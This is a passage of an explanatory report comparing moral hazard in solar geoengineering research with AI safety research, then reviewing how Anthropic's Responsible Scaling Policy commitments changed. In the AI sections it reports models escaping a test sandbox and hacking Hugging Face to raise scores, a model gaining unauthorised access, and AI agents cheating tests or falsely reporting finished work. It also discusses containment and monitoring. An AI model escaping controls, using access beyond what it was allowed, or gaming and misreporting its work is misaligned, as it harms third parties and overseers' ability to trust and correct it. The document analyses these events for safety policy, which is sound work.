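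Part of a much larger experiment on Facebook, reported in Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, points the same way. Advertisements for a large American environmental group reached about 340,000 users in 2018 and 2019. In the first round, about 1.9% of users "liked" the group's page. Calm advertisements about solar geoengineering did about as well as similar ones about clean technology.

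In the next round, advertisements asked users interested in the environment to sign up for a newsletter. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after a message about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89% when the advertisement described solar geoengineering and urged them not to be distracted by it, and 1.25% when it presented the technology as an alternative to emission cuts. Moderates also signed up less often, while the drop among conservatives was small enough to be due to chance. The drops among liberals, roughly 40% to 55%, fit poorly with the "little effect" in the paper's title.

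But when Merk and Wagner used the same messages to ask for "likes", liberals responded to solar geoengineering about as often as to emission cuts. Moderates responded more often if the advertisement warned against being distracted (3.56% compared to 2.55%). People may also ignore an advertisement because it confuses them, or because they dislike solar geoengineering but support emission cuts as firmly as ever. The newsletter result is therefore weak evidence that people lose interest in mitigation, and better evidence that climate campaigns do worse when they talk about solar geoengineering instead of emission cuts.

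### Games in which anyone can use the technology

Unlike a survey respondent, who acts alone, a government must consider what other governments will do with a technology. Economists study this kind of decision with group games played for money.

In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) put 120 students into groups of three. In each round, every player had 100 units of play money and decided how much to invest in preventing a simulated disaster. For the first five rounds, players had no other option and invested about 48 units on average. In the next ten rounds, some players knew they could later use a free technology to reduce the damage. They invested 41 units on average, while players without the technology invested 32.6.

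The players wanted different amounts of cooling, and the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group. Groups ended up with about 25% more cooling than was best for them. Cherry and colleagues think players may have invested more at the start because this reduced the need for the technology, and so limited the harm that its keenest user could do.

Investment still fell over time in both conditions, and the technology only slowed the decline. The change of rules may also have helped slow it, because players often cooperate more when a game seems to start over, and the comparison group had no such break.

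*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) reports a later game in which the technology could fail disastrously. Each group of four had 200 tokens in total and was told that contributing 100 would avert the disaster completely. If a group fell short, any member could use the technology on everyone's behalf at no cost. If it worked, all four kept their remaining tokens, and if it failed, they lost everything. Of the 104 participants, 48 had the technology available and knew the odds in advance, while the other 56 played without it.

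| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups that contributed enough | Players who used the technology when their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 77.9 | 8% | – |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |

A risky technology made players contribute more. When it was equally likely to work or fail, only 15% of players chose to use it, but in a group of four that gives about a 50% chance that at least one will. The safest way to prevent that was to contribute so much that nobody needed the technology. When it was 90% likely to work, this motive disappeared and average contributions were 16% lower than with no technology, although the drop was not statistically significant.

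Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, have since varied how much damage the technology prevents as well as how certain its effects are. Players generally mitigated more when they had the technology, but mitigation fell significantly as the technology became more effective and less uncertain. Players who stood to gain the most from it tended to contribute less to mitigation, while those it could hurt contributed more, to keep it from being used.

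The results of these games are reassuring if solar geoengineering is crude and frightening, but less so if it works well. Research that made it safer and more predictable would remove the fear that led players to cooperate. That might be a sensible trade, as it was for the rational government in the previous section, but the technology would no longer encourage mitigation.

Andrews, Delton and Kline studied leaders in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). In each group, one player was a "policymaker" who decided whether to use simulated geoengineering, and the others were "citizens" who could contribute to preventing a disaster. The technology could fail but could not cause harm. Its availability did not lead citizens to contribute less. Kline explained in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering* (2022) that policymakers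 were still reluctant to use it because they expected that citizens would do so.

The fear of moral hazard can therefore do harm even when moral hazard does not occur, because a group may forgo something that would have helped it. Outside the laboratory, similar expectations might also weaken mitigation directly, because a government that expects its rivals to cut emissions less once they have solar geoengineering may see less point in making expensive cuts of its own.

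### When the remedy raises the alarm

Researchers call an increase in mitigation "inverse moral hazard" or a "clarion call". It may happen because, as Aldy suggested, a drastic remedy makes the danger seem more serious. People may also want deeper emission cuts so that nobody has to use the remedy.

The American survey of April 2024 found some evidence of both. People who had read about solar geoengineering agreed more strongly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, that without emission cuts now, the world would probably have to use unproven and harmful technologies later. They were also less confident, by about 0.14 standard deviations, that technology could solve the problem without large emission cuts. But this extra worry did not measurably increase support for climate policies. Support seemed to rise slightly, by about 0.12 standard deviations, among people who had not been very concerned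 about warming, but it is unclear whether this group truly differed from the rest.

The effect changed what people did or supported in the German study of carbon offsets and in all three games by Cherry's team. It also appeared in a 2021 survey by Cherry and other colleagues, in which Americans with egalitarian and communitarian outlooks became more supportive of a carbon tax. Like the German study, that survey adjusted for answers people gave after reading the text, so its result is uncertain for the same reason. There was no reliable increase in the studies by Fairbrother, by Austin and Converse, or by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, or in the April 2024 survey.

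Fear may explain this pattern. In the games by Cherry's team, one player could impose a harmful technology on everyone else, and mitigation rose. In the game by Andrews and colleagues, the technology was harmless, and they reported no such rise. Survey respondents have no particular reason to think that someone else is about to deploy solar geoengineering.

### From a few minutes to several decades

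Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary people reacting to an unfamiliar idea within an hour or so, whereas the worry is about how governments and industries will act over decades. *Perceptions and communication* (Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public is still unfamiliar with carbon removal, and the American survey suggests the same about solar geoengineering. An opinion formed after reading two paragraphs may not last through years of lobbying, advertising and party politics.

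Games have a similar limit. In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) defend them on the grounds that researchers know exactly which incentives the players face, whereas real politics mixes laws, institutions, beliefs and much else. This makes causes easier to find, but it also means the games leave out oil companies with reserves to protect and ministers who will leave office before the consequences of their decisions arrive. Merk and Wagner suspect that vested interests, and what policymakers believe the public thinks, may matter more than how the public actually reacts.

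There is little evidence from real policy, because nobody has used solar geoengineering on a scale that could cool the planet. *Derrière les portes closes, la politique de géo-ingénierie solaire se déplace*, a Politico story by Hiar (2026), quotes two former government insiders who say that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering the technology but are not yet willing to say so publicly. If the insiders are right, expectations about the technology could begin to affect decisions on emissions before any public document mentions the connection.

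Governments already count carbon removal towards their net targets. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, argue that removal could either prolong the use of fossil fuels or bring net zero sooner, depending on how governments design their policies. Like McLaren, they favour separate requirements for removal and emission cuts. *Beyond ‘doing both’* criticises the common slogan that the world needs both, because people who use it seldom explain how to achieve this. It recommends telling audiences plainly that removal can play only a fairly minor role compared to emission cuts. These arguments about how governments might behave are plausible, but they do not measure how much any government has relaxed its efforts to cut emissions.

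### Should research on solar geoengineering wait?

The experiments give little reason to withhold information about climate technologies from the public. A balanced description does not reliably weaken support for emission cuts, and it may make people take climate change more seriously. It is harder to decide whether scientists should develop the technology, because a working version would be a better excuse for delaying cuts than a description read in a survey.

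John Halstead, who has written on climate change and other catastrophic risks, has argued for delaying research on solar geoengineering. He thinks countries are unlikely to agree to use it until warming has become severe, which is probably decades away, and that scientists could do the necessary research nearer the time. Starting now would therefore bring little benefit, while the prospect of a fix could weaken emission cuts in the meantime. Halstead also thinks other writers have overstated the danger of one country using it alone.

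Suppose, for illustration, that starting research now instead of in 15 years would weaken emission cuts enough to add 2 units of expected harm. Suppose also that using the technology before scientists understood it would cause 30 more units of harm than using it afterward. Delay is then better only if it raises the chance of such premature use by less than 2 in 30, or about 7 percentage points.

The experiments help estimate the 2, but only the part that comes from public opinion, which seems to be close to zero. Most of the case for delay must therefore rest on how governments and companies would respond. The chance of premature use depends on politics, and recent events make it look less remote. According to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, the California company Make Sunsets has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for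 them, though the amounts are far too small to affect the climate. Another company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million from investors.

Supporters of a non-use agreement want governments to rule out solar geoengineering permanently. Writing for the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaigning group, Church (2026) argues in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that nobody can test the technology's effects without using it on a large scale for a long time, which would turn the Earth into a laboratory. On this view, more research would never make the technology safe, but would make it seem normal and encourage companies to develop it. Frank Biermann and other proponents add that the technology is cheap enough for a few countries to use against the wishes of the rest, and that the risks would fall mainly on poorer countries.

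Small experiments can correct errors in the computer models, though Church is right that they cannot settle what a global programme would do. Research can also uncover dangers that would put governments off. A ban would be more valuable if it bound the governments and companies most tempted to go ahead, but they have the least reason to sign it.

The opposing case is that somebody may use the technology in desperation, whether or not scientists have studied it. Andrews and colleagues cite Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, in which a heatwave kills 20 million people in India and the Indian government starts cooling the planet on its own. In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, Roberts (2026) interviews Dakota Gruener, who runs Reflective, a non-profit that aims to speed up research and has catalogued what is not known about putting particles into the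 stratosphere. Scientists still disagree by a factor of two about some of the basic physics. Roberts points out that the need could also come sooner than expected, because air pollution from fossil fuels hides about 0.5°C of warming, which will emerge as countries clean up their energy.

A government that used the technology in a crisis would do less damage if it knew which methods failed and whose rainfall they disrupted. This argument supports research on risks more strongly than it supports building aircraft and particles ready for use. Having the equipment ready makes hasty deployment easier, and the games suggest that confidence in the technology is what weakens mitigation.

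So far, restrictions have mainly affected the more cautious researchers. LatestLY reports that universities cancelled outdoor experiments in Britain and Sweden after campaigners and local communities opposed them, while Make Sunsets launched its balloons without waiting for scientists' approval. Delaying public research while private work continues would leave governments dependent on companies for information about the companies' own product. Governments should instead fund open research on how solar geoengineering would work and fail, and tightly limit commercial development. Successful research would put mitigation most at risk, so governments should make their emission cuts binding before they know the results.

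### Where policy stands in 2026

Governments have not agreed on any of these courses of action. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing from the British Parliament's science office, says that no dedicated, binding international framework covers the research, although existing rules may apply to particular places, substances or activities. Worldwide research funding totaled about $340 million from 2007 to 2025, half of it public. Companies and philanthropists provided more than $60 million in 2025 alone.

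The British government opposes deployment but supports research into its risks and effects. ARIA, a public funding body, is paying for five small outdoor experiments. Mexico has banned deployment over its territory because of Make Sunsets' launches there.

In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, to reinforce an existing one under the Convention on Biological Diversity. This is weaker than the permanent ban Church wants, which African ministers have backed in a series of decisions and which is gaining support among small Pacific island states. Church reports that countries proposed two resolutions on geoengineering at the United Nations Environment Assembly and then withdrew them. In May a working paper from the UN Environment Programme concluded that the evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a viable answer to climate change, and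 called for more research.

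## Could AI safety research make an AI catastrophe more likely?

Some people argued for delaying research on solar geoengineering because they feared that a working fix would weaken other efforts against climate change. Some people who worry about AI make a similar case against parts of AI safety research. They argue that this research can speed up AI development, postpone a failure until it does more damage, hide the small accidents that would have led to regulation, or encourage companies to continue in the hope that later AI will solve the problem.

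### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety research that also produced a better product. Human raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed the method for language models at OpenAI, partly as a first step towards controlling much more capable systems. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 drew heavy investment into AI.

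Critics argue that RLHF made chatbots reliable enough to sell, and that their success attracted investment and new competitors. In their view, the faster development that followed left less time to learn how to control advanced AI, and nobody would have developed RLHF so soon without safety researchers.

*When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes what a system can do from what people can get it to do. Safety research aims to give people more control over a system, and customers pay for that control. A robot that cleaned well but occasionally killed a baby would not sell. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, add that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences can also make a model more capable in general. They call such side effects "capabilities externalities".

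In early 2023, Christiano and a critic tried to estimate how much harm RLHF research had done, in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, which totalled $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano guessed that an extra $10 billion would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought 8 to 16 weeks more likely, because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and because Microsoft and Google had started to race.

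They disagreed more about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well, and that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. On this view, ChatGPT caused a sensation because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The critic pointed to Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft seemed to have trained without RLHF, though that was an outsider's guess. It behaved so badly towards users in its first weeks that the critic called it economically unviable.

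Even on the critic's figures, the harm from lost time would be fairly small. If an extra year of preparation lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, then getting AGI eight weeks sooner, half of the critic's highest estimate, would raise the chance by about 0.15 points, and getting it one week sooner would raise the chance by about 0.02. RLHF would then have done net harm only if making later systems safer lowered the chance by less than the lost time raised it. Defenders add that holding back a useful method may not save much time, because companies that underestimate AI for longer may rush to catch up when they discover their mistake.

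The number of competitors may matter more than the lost weeks. If ChatGPT permanently drew two of the world's richest companies into a race they would otherwise have joined much later, the damage could be larger than calculated. But an impressive chatbot was coming soon anyway, so it is hard to blame RLHF for much of that damage. The argument is stronger against charitable funding for further improvements to RLHF, which companies have every reason to pay for themselves.

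A technique can also do harm by working well on weak systems and badly on strong ones. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes this as the worst case. If dangerous failures appear suddenly at some level of capability, fixing today's minor faults gives developers profitable products and unjustified confidence in the next system. If failures grow gradually, the same research reduces harm at every stage.

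### When a safety score measures capability

If safety and capability are closely connected, a company can train a more capable model and advertise it as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks then in use.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. The score was the weighted combination of results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning that differed most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

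| Safety benchmark | What a good score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answering the way people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike | 33% |
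| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The benchmarks in the top four rows were therefore at least as good at measuring capability as a typical capability test. Those in the bottom two rows measured something that got worse as models became more capable.

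How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues found that, in chat models, one common measure of calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only a 20.1% correlation.

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capabilities, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may really be safer. But developers would have made the model more capable anyway, so the improvement doesn't show what safety research added. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

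The 2024 figures describe models far weaker than today's. Later work supports the idea that developers can improve some kinds of safety separately from general capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods that raised scores for problems such as deception and sycophancy while largely preserving general capability. This rebuts the claim that those methods are safetywashing, but better scores may not mean better behaviour outside the test. Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training.

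### The climber who is bound to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, object to safety measures even if they add nothing to capability. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when four feet above the ground. The chalk will improve the climber's grip but will not prevent the fall, so the climber will fall from higher up and die instead of breaking a few bones. They conclude that a decent bystander should refuse to provide the chalk.

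Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

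Few people will quarrel with the fourth premise, but the others are open to doubt.

Cappelen and colleagues defend the premise that failure is certain by pointing out that safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off-switches. They also compare perfect safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, and say that doing damage requires no precision. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, failure would eventually be almost certain. But if it started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of failure ever happening would be less than 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, and expect that even if safety and danger grew together, danger would sometimes pull ahead. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering and institutions, so nobody should be certain of it.

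There is a deeper problem with the premise that a later first failure is worse. The size of the first disaster matters less than the total harm, as one of their own examples shows. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously the right thing to do, even though the first attack will then be the much larger one on the town.

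Cappelen and colleagues reply that the AI case is less certain, because the town may improve its defences if the village is destroyed. This is fair, but it changes the argument. Suppose that without a safety measure, an early AI accident kills 1 million people and there is a 50% chance of a later disaster that would kill 100 million. The measure would prevent the accident and lower the chance of the later disaster to 30%. Expected deaths are 51 million without the measure and 30 million with it. Withholding the measure is better only if the accident would frighten people into cutting the later risk below 29%, a slightly larger reduction than the measure itself would achieve.

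They also consider the view that people learn from each failure, and reply that their reasoning applies again to every new climb. But that reasoning shows only that postponing a given failure makes it worse, not that a world without safety measures would have only small failures. Unless an early accident stops development, AI keeps getting more powerful and the next accident is larger anyway.

In a footnote, they accept that once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, going higher doesn't make the fall worse. Likewise, if the first AI failure would kill everyone, postponing it gives people more years to live. They reply that AI might do worse things than kill everyone, such as torture people indefinitely. That is possible, but it is a much narrower worry than their original one.

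Not all safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before it fails; some only limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues say they do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release, unless these encourage faster development. They add that a measure could do harm by making the timing of failure less predictable. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If a measure makes failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the average damage rises to 125. However, they give no reason to expect that emergency plans or off-switches would spread out the dates in this way.

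The argument is a valid objection to a safety measure that only postpones a failure, if that failure would otherwise have been small and taught people something useful. How many measures do this depends on what people learn from small failures.

### Small failures as warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* explains that OpenAI had suspended their usual restrictions. It had also cut them off from the internet, except for a service that fetched approved software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and escaped through it. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), after identifying Hugging Face as a possible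 source of material related to the test, they broke in and took information that raised their scores.

After the incident, which many people called a "warning shot", some funders of safety research concluded that a charity that pays to prevent incidents may achieve little, because it also removes the alarm that would have made others do the work. They compare society's safety effort to a thermostat. Alarming incidents worry companies, governments and the public, who then do more about safety. Incidents become rarer, people relax, and the effort falls again.

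Donated safety work can also let a company spend more on capabilities. A company funds safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. Suppose it reaches that point at $100 million a year. If a charity supplies $10 million of the same work for free, the company can cut its own safety spending to $90 million and use the savings to develop its models faster. This is crowding out, as with the town's fire engine and the warehouse owner's watchman. If the charity instead pays for work that the company would never have bought, total safety spending rises to $110 million.

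Some people argue that preventing AI incidents can be harmful. They want AI's failures to be as visible as possible while it is still too weak to seize control, so that governments act in time. They would therefore hold back some methods of monitoring and restraining AI until it becomes dangerous enough to need them. But nobody knows when that will be, and methods that nobody has used in practice may not work when they are needed.

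The response to the Hugging Face incident gives the argument some support. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. But the Hugging Face incident, an attack on another company, got a stronger reaction. OpenAI tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat, and a member of Congress, Greg Casar, called for compulsory safety tests and disclosure of security incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. The Three Mile Island accident had a similar effect on American nuclear operators.

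However, someone who withholds a safeguard in the hope that a small accident will serve as a warning cannot control how large the accident will be, and its victims have not agreed to the risk. Hugging Face is a $4.5 billion company with its own security team, and The Economist points out that a less well-defended organisation might have suffered much more. Booth notes that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse.

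Requiring companies to disclose incidents could also warn the public without anyone having to be harmed. California and New York require large AI companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what had happened. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says that the version passed by the legislature would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it. If companies had to report every escape, the public would learn about the failures that safeguards caught as well as those that hurt somebody. People may react less strongly to a report than to a victim, so disclosure would replace only some of the lost alarm.

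A crisis also does little good if nobody knows what to do next. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Milton Friedman's remark that in a crisis, people reach for "the ideas that are lying around". Safety researchers produce many of those ideas. If they had all stopped work to let problems accumulate, governments might respond to a disaster with rules that did nothing to prevent the next one.

### Leaving safety research to AI

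Several developers hope to use AI to do much of the research needed to make later AI safe. As with the promise of carbon removal, a company that expects a powerful solution later has less reason to slow down now. But while a government can, at least in principle, wait for carbon removal without emitting more carbon, a company that wants AI that is better at safety research has to build more capable AI.

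The developers' first argument is that AI already helps to build its successors, so human safety researchers may not keep up without similar help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of whether AI can provide that help. The task was to train a strong model using only the guidance of a much weaker one, a stand-in for people trying to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could.

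Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting the best existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings, reached 0.97 after five more days. The copies worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training systems, the method produced no statistically significant improvement.

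The copies also tried to cheat. In mathematics, the most common answer was usually right, so one copy ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In coding, one found that it could run the programs and read off the correct results. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, and concluded that automated researchers still need human supervision.

By August, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were working on ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The comparison was not quite equal, because each person submitted one idea after at most eight hours' work, while the agents could try a method, see its score and improve it. But giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results, so they may already need little guidance on problems of this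 kind.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan to have AIs do alignment research could fail even if those AIs are not secretly working against us. They consider a chain in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe, and warn that an assessment could look convincing but be wrong.

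Nobody can safely measure how a very powerful AI system behaves when it could do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. People are bad at such judgements, so an AI trained to satisfy them will learn to produce work that looks right, and its remaining mistakes will be the ones that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Current models already misreport their work on hard problems. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

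The evidence may also be much less varied than it looks. If five safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss the model, the chance that all five fail is at least 1 in 20. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share flaws. Anthropic's April experiment showed a mild form of this. When the nine copies did not get different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

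Errors can also build up when each generation of AI assesses the next. If each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous successor, the chance that ten in a row are sound is only about 60%. In most sciences, someone would later find and correct the mistake, but here it might be discovered only after the dangerous system was in use.

Anthropic replies in its August study that its agents worked on problems where fixes can be tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. It considers such work comparatively safe to automate, and Bowkis and colleagues would probably agree that it is safer than the alternatives. But people must still judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and the safetywashing study shows how often researchers have got that wrong.

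Anthropic's experiments give good reason to use AI for safety research that people can check, but much less reason to build a more dangerous system on the assumption that AI will make it safe, because that requires a kind of judgement that the experiments did not test. Neither the experiments nor the critique by Bowkis and colleagues measures whether the hope of automated research has already made any company less careful.

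### Which safety work is least exposed?

Safety research that exposes danger is the least likely kind to increase the risk of catastrophe. Independent tests of dangerous abilities, accident investigations and accident reporting systems do little to make a product more attractive. They also produce warnings instead of hiding them, and companies have little commercial reason to publish bad news about themselves. The main risk is that a reassuring result leads people to trust a system too much, a false sense of security that Hendrycks and Mazeika warn about. This is a good reason to report what a test could have missed.

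Preparing society for failures is also fairly safe from these objections. Better security for hospitals and power grids limits the damage from any company's AI, even if that company ignores safety research. So does work on how governments could check that other countries are keeping to an AI agreement. These measures could still make people more relaxed about risky development, but they don't make a chatbot easier to sell.

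Technical research on the models themselves is more mixed. The best problems to work on are those that greater capability does not solve, such as sycophancy in the 2024 study. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves both safety and general capability. They give the example of detecting unusual inputs, which can improve without much gain in general capability. Theoretical work is less likely to replace something companies would have done anyway, because it is hard for any one company to keep the benefits to itself. But *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that such work could also supply the last piece needed to make a very dangerous system seem fit to use.

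It is harder to say whether work on containment makes a catastrophe more or less likely. A better sandbox lets a company experiment with more dangerous models, and it stops some incidents that would have alarmed the public. But the employee who spoke to Booth said that OpenAI did not, by default, monitor models during the kind of tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The harm that such basic precautions would prevent is much easier to foresee than any benefit from leaving them out.

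The moral hazard concern applies most strongly to research that makes current products more obedient and reliable. This research helps sales, removes visible faults and replaces work that companies would otherwise fund themselves. It may still be worth doing, particularly if stronger methods build on it, but a charity or government with a limited budget should usually let the companies pay for it.

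## Do AI companies' safety commitments hold under commercial pressure, and what would make them hold?

Safety research reduces risk only if companies use it, even when that delays a product. Many AI companies have promised to do so in safety frameworks they write themselves. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require large developers to publish such frameworks, and California's law also requires them to follow what they publish. But a company still decides most of what it promises and can revise its promises later. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic addresses the new laws mainly in a separate document and still calls this policy voluntary. The policy is the best test of whether such promises last, because it began with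 a firm promise to pause, which the company has since withdrawn.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show some ability to act on its own. Each higher level required stricter security and testing. Anthropic (2023) promised to stop building more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the requirements for the level they had reached. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

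Anthropic said it would assess the danger of its models as if no other advanced AI existed, because a rival's dangerous model would not make one of Anthropic's acceptable. Under that standard, it could not defend a dangerous model by arguing that it added little to the risk from competitors' models.

There was one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, Anthropic widened it in October 2024 so that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then urge the American government to step in. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.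 Many people thought the promise was binding, and GovAI notes that Anthropic did not correct them.

### What replaced it

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It will keep its level 3 protections, which were already in place. It moved the more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers, to the industry list and said it could not commit to following that list unilaterally.

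Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added new duties in exchange. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The report must cover models that only its staff can use if they pose significant extra risks. The company must also keep a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

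An appendix on competitors describes when Anthropic will still delay. It covers only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of a top research team or greatly speed it up.

| Situation when safeguards are not ready | Policy of 2023 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
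| At least one close rival is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No delay required |

A promise is most needed in the situation in the bottom row, because a close and careless rival tempts a company to cut corners. The top row also has a weakness, because the company's lead shrinks while it waits. If the safeguards need nine months of work and the nearest rival is six months behind, Anthropic could resume after six months with a third of the work unfinished.

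Version 3.4 of July 2026, the latest found, keeps these three commitments. Anthropic now adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It had said in April that it was always free to pause, which is true, but that freedom is much weaker than a promise. Other changes strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. The Trust can now approve outside reviewers, but the company has to show fully unredacted risk reports to only 200 or more employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

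Anthropic has also kept revising the definition of "highly capable". In February a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In July the company decided that a model would not qualify if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned, sensibly, that whatever was slowing progress might continue to do so. But the company is setting a threshold that would burden it if one of its own models qualified.

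### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic (2026) reported mixed results from the original policy. The need to meet level 3 had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company had put the full set of protections in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. The thresholds were less successful. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

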